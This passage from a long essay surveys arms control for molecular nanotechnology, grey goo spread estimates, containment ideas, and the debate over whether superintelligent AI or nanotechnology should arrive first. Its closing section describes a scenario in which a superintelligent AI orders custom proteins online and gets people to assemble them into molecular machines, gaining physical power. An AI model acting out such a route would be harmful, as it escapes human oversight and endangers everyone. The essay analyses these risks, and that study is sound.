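Gubrud also wanted nuclear disarmament to continue, although he had argued that nuclear weapons might discourage a nanotechnic war. He seems to have seen disarmament as part of a process in which states would learn to trust each other enough to do without large arsenals and eventually form a single international security system. If they disarmed without forming that system, they would give up the main restraint on war in his account.

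Altmann advocates preventive arms control, which means limiting dangerous weapons before anyone deploys them. Researchers first study what a technology could do and how armed forces might use it. They then assess its effects on existing treaties and the laws of war, on military stability, and on people, society and the environment. If it looks dangerous enough, they work out possible limits and how to verify them, and governments negotiate. For ordinary nanotechnology, for instance, he proposes banning nearly all mobile machines smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres. Inspectors could check this mostly by eye, without understanding how the machines worked.

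He has no similar list for assemblers because, as he explains in *Military Nanotechnology*, nobody can design limits until they know what form the technology would take. He recommends studying whether it is feasible, when it might arrive and how inspectors could verify a treaty, so that proposals are ready before commercial and military pressure becomes too strong.

Some supporters of molecular nanotechnology opposed any such treaty. The Foresight Institute argued in its 2000 guidelines that even a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. Altmann replied that by this logic no arms treaty would be worth signing, because verification is never perfect. He argued that governments should instead ask whether undetected cheating would be more dangerous than having no limits. He expected every capable country to develop military uses if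 there were no treaty.

His test is reasonable, but assemblers would make it harder to pass. Unlike a hidden tank, a hidden assembler could copy itself, so a state that hid just one might have the beginnings of an army. If the assemblers doubled daily, inspectors would have about three months to find them before they became a million tonnes of machinery. If they doubled every 1,000 seconds, inspectors might have only a day.

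Altmann accepted that inspections would have to be as intrusive as those governments carry out within their own countries, and that armed forces could hardly keep secrets under them. He concluded that states might eventually have to rely less on their own armies and more on international law, enforced by a strong international authority. In the meantime, he wanted the United States to slow its work on military nanotechnology. It was then spending four to ten times as much in this area as the rest of the world combined, so he thought it could do this for a considerable time without falling behind.

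Vandermolen agreed that the world needed international regulation after comparing the alternatives. He thought leaving the technology to the market would probably produce several successful programmes and then an arms race. A ban would be hard to verify, since assemblers need no exotic materials. Poor countries would also have strong reasons to break it, because the technology could give them clean water, power and housing. Control by the United States alone would cause resentment, and a purely American project might lose to one that drew on scientists from around the world.

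Vandermolen preferred an international organisation that would develop a nanofactory first and share restricted versions with everyone, an idea he took from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. Countries with access to the benefits would have less reason to run their own programmes. He admitted that such an organisation would be extremely difficult to set up and would take many years of diplomacy. It would also have to succeed before any competitor, and Gubrud thought nobody would have such a lead. The plan would be more realistic if most of the leading states joined, because they would no longer be competing with the organisation.

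A more hopeful reply is that the states likely to develop nanotechnology first would want neither suicide nor conquest. The states Gubrud expected to lead the race were mostly rich democracies that already traded with one another and had little to gain from a war. He thought democratic leaders would probably be appalled by the idea of an unprovoked attack on a large country, even one that had lost its nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to doubt that a leader would use a temporary advantage to take over the world, but it is less reassuring about a crisis, when each government may attack because it fears the other is about to. Gubrud pointed to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when neither superpower wanted a nuclear war but, in his view, a few accidents or bad decisions could still have started one.

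## Could the first owner keep the technology contained?

The first owner of an assembler could probably prevent accidents, but it would have to police the whole world to keep the technology from everyone else for long. Drexler explained in *Engines of Creation* that dangerous replicators are simpler to design than defences against them. A replicator only has to feed, survive and copy itself, while a defence has to find it anywhere on Earth, tell it apart from harmless objects and destroy it faster than it spreads, without ruining its surroundings. The danger would therefore last from the first assembler until somebody had built the defences.

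People had worried about runaway self-copying machines since the 1910s, but Freitas and Merkle credit Drexler with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular ones.

### Replicators that could not live outside

Eric Drexler's simplest tactic was isolation, keeping replicators behind walls. This should work well for simple replicators, which would have no intelligence and would not be designed to escape. It would not stop a thief from taking them or a government from ordering the laboratory to hand them over.

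Drexler also proposed replicators that could not survive if they escaped. Living things have survival skills because their ancestors needed them, but an engineer designing a replicator from scratch could leave such skills out. The Foresight Institute's guidelines, which grew out of a workshop that Drexler and eleven others attended in 1999, list several ways to do this. A replicator could depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature. It could receive its instructions by broadcast and stop copying itself when the broadcast ended. It could also be built to stop working after a set date.

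A harmless replicator might still evolve into a dangerous one. In living things, a copying error usually changes one small part of the genetic instructions and leaves the rest working, so occasionally an error is an improvement. The guidelines recommend encrypting a replicator's instructions so that a single copying error garbles all of them. A faulty copy would then fail completely, leaving no working variants for natural selection to favor.

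These precautions would protect the world from a careful owner's mistakes, but anyone who had the design and wanted a weapon could remove them. Jacobstein (2006) concedes in a later version, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls.

The guidelines were also voluntary. Their model was the US National Institutes of Health's rules on recombinant DNA, which privately funded biologists followed although they did not have to. Foresight hoped that insurers would offer discounts to developers who complied, and that only those who agreed to the guidelines would get access to the most powerful tools. From 2004, organisations could score their own compliance. Jacobstein admits that open discussion of long-term risks and regulation made the guidelines harder to accept. The precedent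 from biology is encouraging about ordinary researchers, who had little to gain by ignoring the rules, but a state in an arms race might gain a great deal by doing so.

### Sharing assemblers without giving them away

An owner who kept every assembler locked up would give everyone else a strong reason to build their own. As a compromise, Drexler proposed limited assemblers, which could make certain useful products but not weapons or unrestricted assemblers. The owner could hand these out widely, but their safety would depend on nobody finding a way to remove the limits and on the owner judging correctly which products were harmless.

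Researchers would want more freedom than that, so Drexler proposed the sealed assembler laboratory. A researcher could build anything inside it and study the results, but no object could leave. Such a laboratory could be tiny, since the Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of *Unbounding the Future*, points out that a few cubic micrometres would hold millions of components. To a device a micrometre across, a wall one centimetre thick would be like one about 17 kilometres thick to a person. A spark of static electricity would incinerate the device.

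A sealed laboratory would contain the machines built in it but not the knowledge gained there. A researcher could use one to perfect a weapon and then take the design to anyone who had an unrestricted assembler. Sealed laboratories would therefore keep the technology contained only while the first owner controlled every unrestricted assembler.

Drexler suggested that the first owner could keep that control by destroying the records of how the first assembler was built. That assembler would probably come from a long series of difficult steps. Once it had built limited assemblers and sealed laboratories, its owner could destroy the notes and equipment so that no one could steal them. But the people who did the work would remember much of it, and everyone else would know that it was possible. Some of the records might also be public already. CBN, for instance, cannot take back the methods it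 has published.

### How fast could grey goo spread?

Drexler warned in 1986 that tough artificial "bacteria" might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Freitas examined this fear in his 2000 paper on runaway replicators. In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), Finney thanked him for adding hard numbers to a debate full of generalities, though he had several concerns about the paper. It also reached the US officials in charge of President Clinton's nanotechnology initiative, according to Edge.

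Freitas started with a replicator of 70 million atoms that copied itself every 100 seconds. If food were everywhere and neither heat nor distance limited the copying, its descendants would consume the biosphere in about two hours. He then considered what would slow them down.

Replicators drifting on the wind at ten metres a second would need about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point, but only six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced points. An accident would begin in one place, whereas an attacker could choose thousands, so distance protects people much better against accidents than against attacks.

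Heat is a tighter limit. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, replicators that warmed the Earth by about 4 °C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Freitas thought climate scientists would notice that much warming immediately. His 20 months seems to cover only the last doubling. By his own rule, all the doublings slowed by heat would together take about twice as long. Replicators that worked slowly enough to hide their heat would need many years, and they would have to eat between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the biosphere each year to outpace its regrowth.

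Heat would be more useful for detecting fast replicators than for stopping them. By Freitas's formula, the last doubling could take as little as twelve days if the replicators heated the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. The warning could also be short, because replicators that doubled every 1,000 seconds would go from producing enough heat to warm the Earth by 4 °C to producing enough to boil water in about five doublings, or an hour and a half. The Earth itself would take longer to warm up. Freitas therefore wanted satellites to monitor continuously for local hot spots, which should appear well before the global average temperature changes.

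He also considered replicators that would grow on something other than living things and destroy the biosphere afterwards or as a side effect.

| Replicator | What it would use | Freitas's estimate | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey plankton | Methane on the seabed and carbon dioxide dissolved in the sea | Detectable at about 20,000 tonnes, less than a billionth of the carbon available | Warmer water near the seabed |
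| Grey dust | Carbon dioxide in the air, and sunlight | Blocks out the sun in two days | Sunlight dims by 1 per cent, 3½ hours before full darkness |
| Grey lichen | Rock and sunlight | Matches the mass of all living things in 2.6 years | Strange particles in soil samples |

Grey dust would leave the least time to respond. The two-day estimate assumes that wind does not limit its spread, so dust from a single accident would take much longer. Freitas proposed countering the dust by launching 88 kilograms of non-replicating robots from each of a million sites, roughly one per town. The robots would carry a net covering the whole Earth, with holes less than half a micrometre across, and sweep the atmosphere in about 24 hours. If the first warning came 3½ hours before darkness, they would be too slow to prevent it. They could still catch up, because the dust would stop growing exponentially once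 its particles began to shade one another.

The million launch sites would have to be ready in advance, and the robots would have to be built with advanced nanotechnology. Freitas's other defences also assume that the defenders have technology as sophisticated as the replicators. His paper gives good reasons to think that a prepared world could survive grey goo. It is much less reassuring about the months just after the first assembler is built, when people might detect a replicator but have nothing to use against it.

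He thought a true accident was very unlikely, because a machine that could digest every kind of living matter would be extremely complicated and somebody would have to work on it for a long time. In the near term, he worried more about simpler replicators that ate one uniform material, such as the rubber in tyres or the tar in roads. He called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial life in non-biological hardware, though not on computer simulations of it.

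By 2004 Drexler had a simpler answer, the nanofactory, which he and Chris Phoenix argued needs no free-moving replicators. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that talk of grey goo had hampered public debate and diverted attention from serious issues, including strategic competition.

Their argument addresses most of the risk of an accident, because a company has no reason to build something dangerous that is also less efficient, but someone could still build a replicator on purpose. Treder wrote in the Foresight Institute's *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern* that "the factories can't run amok, but the people using them might." Jacobstein thought terrorists could build a replicator, though with considerable difficulty.

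### Shields against accidents and against weapons

Drexler's remaining tactic was the active shield, an automatic defence that finds and destroys hostile replicators, much as white blood cells attack bacteria. Unlike his other tactics, it could deal with replicators that were already loose, whoever had built them.

*Major Technologies* (Brown 1999) quotes Yudkowsky's view that active shields might stop malfunctioning assemblers but were otherwise "a pipe dream", because military replicators would defeat them every time. Brown had been thinking of accidents and agreed that military action was different.

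Yudkowsky said little about why the shields would lose, but a plausible reason is that a weapons designer could prepare for them in a way that an accident could not. The designer could obtain a copy of the shield, test thousands of replicators against it, and release one that it missed in many places at once. Another contributor to the Extropians' list, den Otter, suggested exploiting replicators' need to avoid eating each other, presumably by making people and buildings look like replicators. That might work well against an accident, but a military designer could change the recognition signal as soon as the defenders had learned it.

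That August, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, guessed how long various products would take after nanotechnology arrived:

| Time | Expected product |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Military attack replicators |
| 6 months | Spaceships |
| 1 year | Active shields against grey goo |
| 2 years | A working colony on the Moon |
| 4 years | Uploads |
| Never | Shields against military replicators |

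He gave no calculations, so the order is more informative than the dates. His timeline leaves nine months in which people could build attack replicators but had no shield even against accidents. Freitas's figures suggest that if somebody released replicators after three months and they warmed the Earth by only 4 °C, they would still be far from finished when the shields arrived. If they raised the average temperature to 27 °C, the phase limited by heat would last about seven months, and they might finish before the shields were ready.

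An attacker would not need to consume the whole biosphere. Freitas thought an attacker's best strategy was to let replicators multiply quietly, then order them all to stop copying and start destroying. While the replicators were multiplying, the defenders would have three advantages: they could have huge numbers of machines in place beforehand, their machines would not have to copy themselves or hide, and breaking a complex machine is usually easier than building one. Only the first advantage would remain fully effective once the destruction began.

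The defenders would need to find the replicators early. Freitas calculates that about 40 grams of them could destroy enough tissue to kill a person in one second, while a milligram would take about 60 years. A defence that could detect a milligram would have plenty of time. This applies only to machines that kill by drilling through tissue, and a weapon that released a poison might need far less material.

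To protect all plants and animals in this way, Freitas imagined about 10^21 tiny monitors that would inspect every one of their cells about once a year. Together they would fit into a cube ten metres on a side and use about ten gigawatts. These quantities are modest, but the system would put machines inside every human body, and everybody on Earth would have to trust whoever controlled them.

Jacobstein warned that attackers might also reprogram a shield to attack what it was meant to protect, as the immune system does in autoimmune diseases. He expected attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, like predators and prey, but still thought shields were worth building. Yudkowsky's "never" is stronger than his argument supports, since people survive with immune systems that sometimes fail. But an infection usually spares most of the population, and a replicator that got past the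 shield might not.

### A leading force that stops everyone else

If weapons arrive before shields, the leading force will need more time to build the shields. Drexler answered that it would use its advantage to stop its rivals from catching up. A small lead could then last as long as the leader wanted. But stopping every rival would mean watching laboratories all over the world, shutting down any project that came close to developing the technology, and overruling governments that objected.

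A power that could do this would be at least close to a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single highest decision-making agency. The leading force might let other countries set their own taxes and run their own courts. But if no state could build an assembler without its permission, and none could resist it, those countries would govern themselves only because it allowed them to. The leading force might lift the ban once reliable shields existed, but nobody could make it do so.

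A single dominant power, or singleton, could end the arms race and give engineers time to build defences properly, but the whole world would then depend on one organisation's judgment. Rival states limit the damage from one government's mistakes, because people can compare the results, flee to another country or get help from outside. Under a singleton, a faulty shield or a bad law could affect everyone at once. Even if the first government meant well, its successors, or a small group of officials who seized the controls, would have the same power. People would have very little left to bargain with if the government no longer needed their labour, as Drexler feared.

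Reaching this position might be as dangerous as living under it. Brown doubted that an owner with a few weeks' lead would act decisively enough to use it. He expected a very short arms race and then a war that might leave only some of the winning side's soldiers and leaders alive. Yudkowsky imagined that the first assembler belonged to Zyvex, an American company trying to build one. Either the US government would confiscate it, or Zyvex would have to hide it until the company could defeat the government. If the government took the assembler, it might conquer the world or try to keep the secret, and if the secret got out, another country might launch a nuclear attack. Yudkowsky expected this scenario to end in either a dictatorship or a war.

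### A factory that asks permission

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Treder and Phoenix founded in 2002, wanted to avoid both outcomes. It told Cascio (2006), in *Revolution in a Box*, that it opposed a monopoly by any one nation, bloc or multinational company.

Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, proposed the restricted nanofactory that Vandermolen later favoured, a machine about the size of a microwave oven that almost everyone could own. It would work like this:

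1. The owner chooses a product, and the factory asks a central controller for permission to make it.
2. The factory checks that the design carries the controller's cryptographic signature, and refuses to build it otherwise.
3. The factory reports its condition to the controller, including any attempt to open it.
4. If it loses its connection, it permanently disables itself.

The factory could make copies of itself, but each copy would have the same restrictions. Inventors could still create new products from ready-made blocks a thousand atoms wide. A block might contain a motor or a computer. As long as no block contained machinery for positioning molecules, nobody could assemble the blocks into an unrestricted nanofactory.

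Phoenix and Treder wanted wide access partly for safety, because people who could not get the benefits legally would turn to a black market or start their own project. A second project would be much easier than the first and, in their view, much more dangerous.

They thought the controls could be "virtually unbreakable", which seems too optimistic. They cited digital rights management, the software locks that publishers put on music and films, as a coming use of the same techniques, and people have repeatedly broken those locks. Breaking the controls on one restricted factory would be enough to make an unrestricted one, which could then multiply within hours. A corrupt official with access to the signing keys could bypass the controls without breaking them.

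The approval system could also go wrong in more ordinary ways. *Minimizing the harm of nanotech regulation* (Peter, 2007), on the Bayesian Investor Blog, predicted that established manufacturers would use the danger of weapons as an excuse to keep ordinary goods expensive. The Center itself told Cascio that restricting open-source design, in which volunteers share their work freely, might do little to reduce the number of new weapons but would probably slow the development of defences. It thought that a worldwide ban on private nanofactories would be oppressive and probably impossible to enforce.

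The largest difficulty is deciding who would run the controller. The Center wanted a single international administration, so that no country would have a monopoly. But an agency that could refuse any design and remotely disable factories on which whole countries depended would have much of the power of a singleton. Broad membership and independent courts might make it safer than a single state with the same power, but would also make it slower to set up. The Center accepted that designing the administration would be extremely difficult and getting governments to adopt it harder still, according to KurzweilAI's *CRN Calls for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003).

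Treder (2008), in *Nanotechnology and the Potential for Global Governance*, recalled that most people had dismissed the idea of a world administration as unachievable, ill-advised or both. He now thought it might not be necessary, and he was cautiously optimistic that governments were learning to act together. As one example, he cited serious talk of a UN-approved operation to force aid into Burma, whose military rulers were obstructing relief after a cyclone. The operation never took place, although it would have been a much smaller step for governments than handing control of their factories to an international agency.

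## Which should come first, nanotechnology or superintelligent AI?

Superintelligent AI now looks likely to arrive long before molecular assemblers. Around 2000, Yudkowsky and Bostrom both wanted AI to come first, because they hoped a well-designed AI could protect people from nanotechnology and did not expect nanotechnology to protect people from AI. But their argument is a reason to hurry AI development only if a delay would not make AI much safer.

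The order seemed to matter because each technology would speed up the other. The second might therefore follow the first within a few years or even months, and whoever controlled the first would have great influence over how the second turned out.

### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

Worry about nanotechnology gave Yudkowsky a new reason to build superintelligent AI as fast as possible, which he later admitted he had already been planning to do. *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dates his first doubts about nanotechnology to 1997 or 1998, when other enthusiasts were saying that defence against molecular weapons would be easy. Some imagined impregnable walls of diamond. He pointed out that diamond does not withstand a nuclear bomb, and that programmers could not even secure computer networks in which they controlled every bit. The argument made him notice for the first time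 that humanity might die out, and he decided to speed up AI development so that AI would arrive before nanotechnology.

In January 1999, Yudkowsky told the Extropians' list that humanity would most likely be ended by grey goo or by a nuclear war provoked by the threat of nanotechnology, and that the best hope was a seed AI. He expected the outcome to be decided by 2025, with 2005 to 2040 as the widest range. In another message early that year, he gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI to surpass people, but he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015.

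In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) attached a timetable to these fears. He estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and no other breakthrough sped it up. He gave nanotechnology a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. His midpoint had been 2012, but he moved it to 2010 or earlier because of recent laboratory results and new investment. He estimated 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading.

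On these estimates, AI would arrive about ten years after nanotechnology, so he set a target of 2010 for finishing a seed AI and said that 2005 would be better. He thought this was possible because AI research was cheap, fairly easy to speed up, and could get started with about $100,000. He saw no hope of speeding up uploading by thirty years.

He also planned for nanotechnology arriving first, and proposed designing space stations in advance so that some people would survive a war on Earth. If nanotechnology provoked a nuclear war instead, he expected it to set civilisation back by ten to fifty years and leave the survivors facing the same race between nanotechnology and AI, so he suggested storing AI research somewhere it might survive, such as Australia.

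Yudkowsky preferred AI to nanotechnology for moral as well as practical reasons. In August 1999, he accepted that the two would be equally destructive as weapons but added that "an AI can have a conscience". An AI might therefore refuse an order, unlike an assembler, which would build whatever its owner wanted.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes how such an AI might make nanotechnology safe by becoming a kind of operating system for the solar system, which Yudkowsky called a Sysop. People could do as they liked with any matter they owned, except that the Sysop would prevent them from doing things like turning it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house. This resembles the restricted nanofactory that Phoenix and Treder proposed, but with an AI instead of an international agency deciding what to allow. Yudkowsky thought that people abuse power because they evolved a tendency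 to do so, and that a designed mind need not have that tendency. But if the designers made a mistake in the AI's goals, nobody could overrule it.

### The case for uploading

Den Otter, who argued with Yudkowsky on the Extropians' list that August, wanted people to upload themselves and improve their own minds. He saw no reason to trust an AI more than himself, and he thought the armed forces might well be the first to have one. He also thought a hostile superintelligence would be far worse than grey goo, because people could trick or avoid mindless replicators, while a superintelligence would keep inventing new ways to attack them.

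Den Otter had also found an inconsistency in Yudkowsky's dates. Yudkowsky expected assemblers in about 2015, and nearly everything Drexler had described within a year of that, but did not expect uploading until 2040. Den Otter thought 2020 was more likely for uploading.

Yudkowsky conceded that his date for uploading had left out nanotechnology. He thought nanotechnology might make uploading possible by 2019, but he expected military replicators long before then and doubted that the world would last that long. He also thought an uploading project would be harder to hide from a hostile government than an AI project, because programmers could try to run an AI on a network of home computers, using encryption, while uploading would require either nanotechnology or a huge laboratory.

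Yudkowsky admitted that he might be as naive about the military uses of AI as he thought others were about those of nanotechnology. He guessed that a self-improving AI would jump so quickly from below human intelligence to far above it that nobody would have time to misuse the AI. But a jump that fast would also leave no time to correct a mistake.

"Total Nano Domination" gave another reason to worry about uploads that arrived after nanotechnology. Nanocomputers might run the first working uploads at 10,000 times human speed, fast enough to do a year's research in about 50 minutes. A team with a one-day lead could use its uploads to design faster uploads, and its rivals might never catch up. If uploads came before nanocomputers, they might run at a hundredth of human speed and give their owners no special advantage. Uploading would therefore be least destabilising without nanotechnology,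 but it would also be hardest to achieve then.

### Bostrom's argument

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) made a more general case for getting superintelligence first. He ranked the ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly die out, roughly by likelihood, though only as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, and accidental grey goo sixth.

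Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop a technology with large commercial value. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if it released a destructive replicator. He thought people had more influence over how fast technologies developed, and perhaps over their order. He therefore proposed differential technological development: slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology should be in place before many independent powers can use it to attack.

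Bostrom included superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it could advise governments and would make nanotechnology advance faster, which would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and adequate defences. If the defences would take nine months longer to build than the replicators, an AI that made all the work ten times faster would cut the gap to less than a month. Nanotechnology, by contrast, would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. Bostrom allowed one main exception. People who thought it important for superintelligence to come from uploads might want nanotechnology first, because it would make uploading much easier.

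Much of this argument depends on his remark that people will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point whatever they do. That is true if somebody will eventually build one, but how great the danger is may depend on when. With an extra ten years, researchers might learn how to give an AI reliable goals and check that it had them, and governments might agree on rules. Differential technological development can support delaying superintelligence just as well as hurrying it, because safety research is a protective technology and would have more time to get ahead if AI advanced more slowly.

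### How much safer would a later AI have to be?

A calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Let *n* be the probability that nanotechnology destroys humanity if it arrives before superintelligence. Let *a*₁ be the probability that superintelligence destroys humanity if it arrives first, and *a*₂ the probability that it does so if it arrives second and humanity has survived nanotechnology. Assume that a superintelligence that turns out well removes all danger from nanotechnology.

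If AI comes first, the total risk is *a*₁. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is *n* + *a*₂(1 − *n*). AI first is therefore safer only if

*a*₁ < *n* + *a*₂(1 − *n*)

Suppose that *n* is 0.2 and *a*₁ is 0.3. If a delay would lower the AI risk, *a*₂, to 0.2, the total risk with nanotechnology first is 0.36, so AI first is safer. If the delay would lower *a*₂ to 0.1, the total is 0.28, so nanotechnology first is safer. The two orders are equally risky when *a*₂ is 0.125, so the delay would have to cut the AI risk by more than half to make up for facing nanotechnology without an AI's help.

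If delay doesn't change the risk from AI, building AI first is safer whenever nanotechnology carries any risk. Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate of a 70 per cent chance of extinction led to the same conclusion in a different way. If nanotechnology accounted for all of that risk, building AI first would be safer as long as *a*₁ was below 0.7, even if a later AI would have been perfectly safe, so anyone who believed those figures had a good reason to build AI quickly.

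The result also depends on the assumption that a good AI would remove all the danger. In the example with *a*₂ at 0.2, if the AI only halved the nanotechnology risk, from 0.2 to 0.1, the total risk with AI first would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.37. This is slightly higher than the 0.36 for the other order.

### Nanocomputers as a shortcut to AI

Delaying AI might also make it more dangerous, if nanocomputers arrived in the meantime. In July 2000, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology's first products would cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram, too much for anything except nanocomputers, and that prices would then fall tenfold every year or so. At that rate, a material that started at a million dollars a gram would take about nine years to reach a dollar a kilogram. People would have extremely powerful computers long before nanotechnology made other goods cheap.

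An AI programmer could use this power to make up for a lack of understanding. Yudkowsky's example in *The Plan to Singularity* was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He believed it had examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two. The usual figure is 200 million positions a second, but the argument holds with either number. A crude seed AI running on nanocomputers might try huge numbers of changes to its own design until it found some that worked, and the improved version would be better at finding more.

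In 2000 he saw this as an opportunity. He thought the best preparation for nanotechnology arriving first was to design a brute-force AI that could start running almost as soon as somebody built a nanocomputer. He worried that governments might classify nanocomputers as military equipment and keep them from AI researchers like himself.

By 2008 he feared the same shortcut, writing that if nanocomputers existed, he would expect somebody to use them to brute-force an AI that did not care about people, and that the world would end soon afterwards. With more computing power, a programmer needs to understand less to make an AI work, but still needs to know how to give it good goals. In the calculation above, nanocomputers would therefore raise *a*₂, perhaps above *a*₁.

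One reader doubted that any realistic amount of computing power would be enough. The computing needed for blind search does grow quickly. If a program has thirty options at each step, looking one step further ahead takes thirty times as much computing, so a billionfold increase allows only about six more steps.

But developers have since found better uses for computing power than blind search. They have trained very capable AI systems on enormous numbers of ordinary chips, and they still do not fully understand how these systems work. This supports Yudkowsky's fear that computing power could partly replace understanding, and it suggests that this does not require nanocomputers.

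### Stopping instead

Yudkowsky changed his mind about rushing AI in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls realising that the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have killed everyone, if the proposal was coherent enough to do anything. He had constructed careful arguments for accepting the risk, but they did not make the risk any smaller. He decided that he should have refused to go ahead until he knew it was safe.

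He had come to think that *a*₁ was close to 1 for anyone who built an AI without knowing how to make it safe. If *a*₁ were 0.95, even his old fear of nanotechnology would not clearly justify hurrying. With *n* at 0.7, waiting would be safer if the delay brought the AI risk below about 83 per cent.

The usual objection to solving safety first is that somebody more careless will build powerful AI in the meantime. Yudkowsky had once made this objection himself, but he now suspected that AI researchers could vividly imagine a rival beating them and could not really imagine killing everyone by mistake. In the comments on his essay, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted that making AI safe would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving safety first would be unlikely to win the race. Another reader replied that there is no point in building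 it faster unless you know that the result will be good.

Legg's objection is strong against a single developer stopping, because this might change who builds the first superintelligence without changing the date by much. It is much weaker if all the leading developers stop together.

Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had proposed something like this in *Wired* in April 2000. He had been taken aback by the inventor Ray Kurzweil's argument that sentient robots were a near-term possibility. Joy feared that robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines could all copy themselves, and that small groups or even individuals might cause a catastrophe with them. He called for relinquishment, or giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for some kinds of knowledge. He hoped that inspections, like those for chemical and biological weapons,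 and a code of conduct for scientists would make this work. If people gave up both nanotechnology and superintelligent AI, they would not have to choose which to develop first.

Many transhumanists thought this was impossible, and the Foresight Institute's objection to banning assemblers applied here too. In 1999, Yudkowsky told den Otter that he could not stop nanotechnology, only keep the people he had some influence over from developing it, and that they were probably the best people to have it. Bostrom also counted a permanent halt to technological progress as an existential disaster, because humanity would never fulfil its potential.

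These replies are stronger against permanently giving up a technology than against pausing it. Bostrom himself wanted a coalition of states to restrict assemblers until defences were ready, and to force unwilling countries to comply if persuasion failed. A pause in AI development should be easier to enforce than limits on assemblers, because the most advanced systems now depend on huge data centres of specialised chips, which are easier to find than Yudkowsky's network of home computers.

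### The forecasts in late 2026

Yudkowsky's dates for nanotechnology have turned out much worse than his date for AI.

| Yudkowsky's expectation in 1999–2000 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology between 2002 and 2020, probably by about 2010 | Nobody has built an assembler |
| A war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 | It did not happen |
| AI in 2020 at the current pace | AI has not yet surpassed the best experts at virtually everything, but some forecasters expect this within a few years |
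| Uploading in 2040 without nanotechnology | Nobody has uploaded a human brain |
| Either a superintelligence or a catastrophe by 2025, or by 2040 at the latest | Neither has happened |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean that a company would rather rely on the AI alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

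If they are right, Yudkowsky's date for AI was less than ten years too early. His midpoint for nanotechnology has already proved at least sixteen years too early. He presented the dates as estimates of how far away each technology was at the current pace, not as firm predictions, but he used the nanotechnology date as the deadline for his whole plan.

AI forecasts can also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that within three months, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. As recently as August, the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues now infer from METR's estimate had less than a 4 per cent chance even under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group. But the AI forecasts would have to be wrong by many years for the assembler to arrive first.

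AI's lead removes Yudkowsky's original reason for hurrying. Since nobody is close to building an assembler, postponing superintelligence for a few years would add very little risk from nanotechnology. If *n* were 0.01 and *a*₁ were still 0.3, a delay would be worthwhile even if it reduced the AI risk only to 0.29. Other dangers that a superintelligence might prevent, such as engineered plagues, would favor hurrying only if the risk they posed during the delay outweighed the gain in AI safety.

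Lifland and colleagues want the whole AI industry to pause, or at least slow down substantially, and then want governments to reach an international agreement. They say companies are not on track to give a superhuman AI researcher the right goals, and that letting one with the wrong goals design its successors would be extremely dangerous. They also think China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps the AI itself, so the company that built it could not count on a long lead in which to be careful.

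## How might a superintelligent AI obtain nanotechnology?

A superintelligent AI might obtain nanotechnology by designing the first molecular machines itself and getting people to make them, perhaps without revealing what the machines were for. No known law of nature rules this out. But the AI would probably need many experiments, which take time however fast it can think. Success within days is therefore much less plausible than success within months or years.

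Writers on AI risk use the scenario to explain how a program with no body could gain physical power. In the scenario, sending messages may be enough, because companies and individuals will make objects from instructions if they are paid. This is a response to an objection often raised by people new to the idea of dangerous AI, that an AI stuck inside a computer could not build or break anything.

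### From a week to a story called Sable

In 1996, Clemmensen imagined a superintelligence that would acquire companies and machine tools before it made assemblers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), drafted by 2006, describes a scenario in which an AI gets nanotechnology without acquiring companies. The AI thinks a million times faster than people and has solved the protein folding problem. It orders proteins of its own design over the internet and gets somebody to mix them. The proteins form a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better machines until it has molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought this might take about a week, which would feel to the AI like more than 19,000 years.

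He called the goal "rapid infrastructure", meaning any way of changing the outside world quickly and on a large scale. Molecular nanotechnology would qualify because it would work fast and could build copies of itself from the atoms around it.

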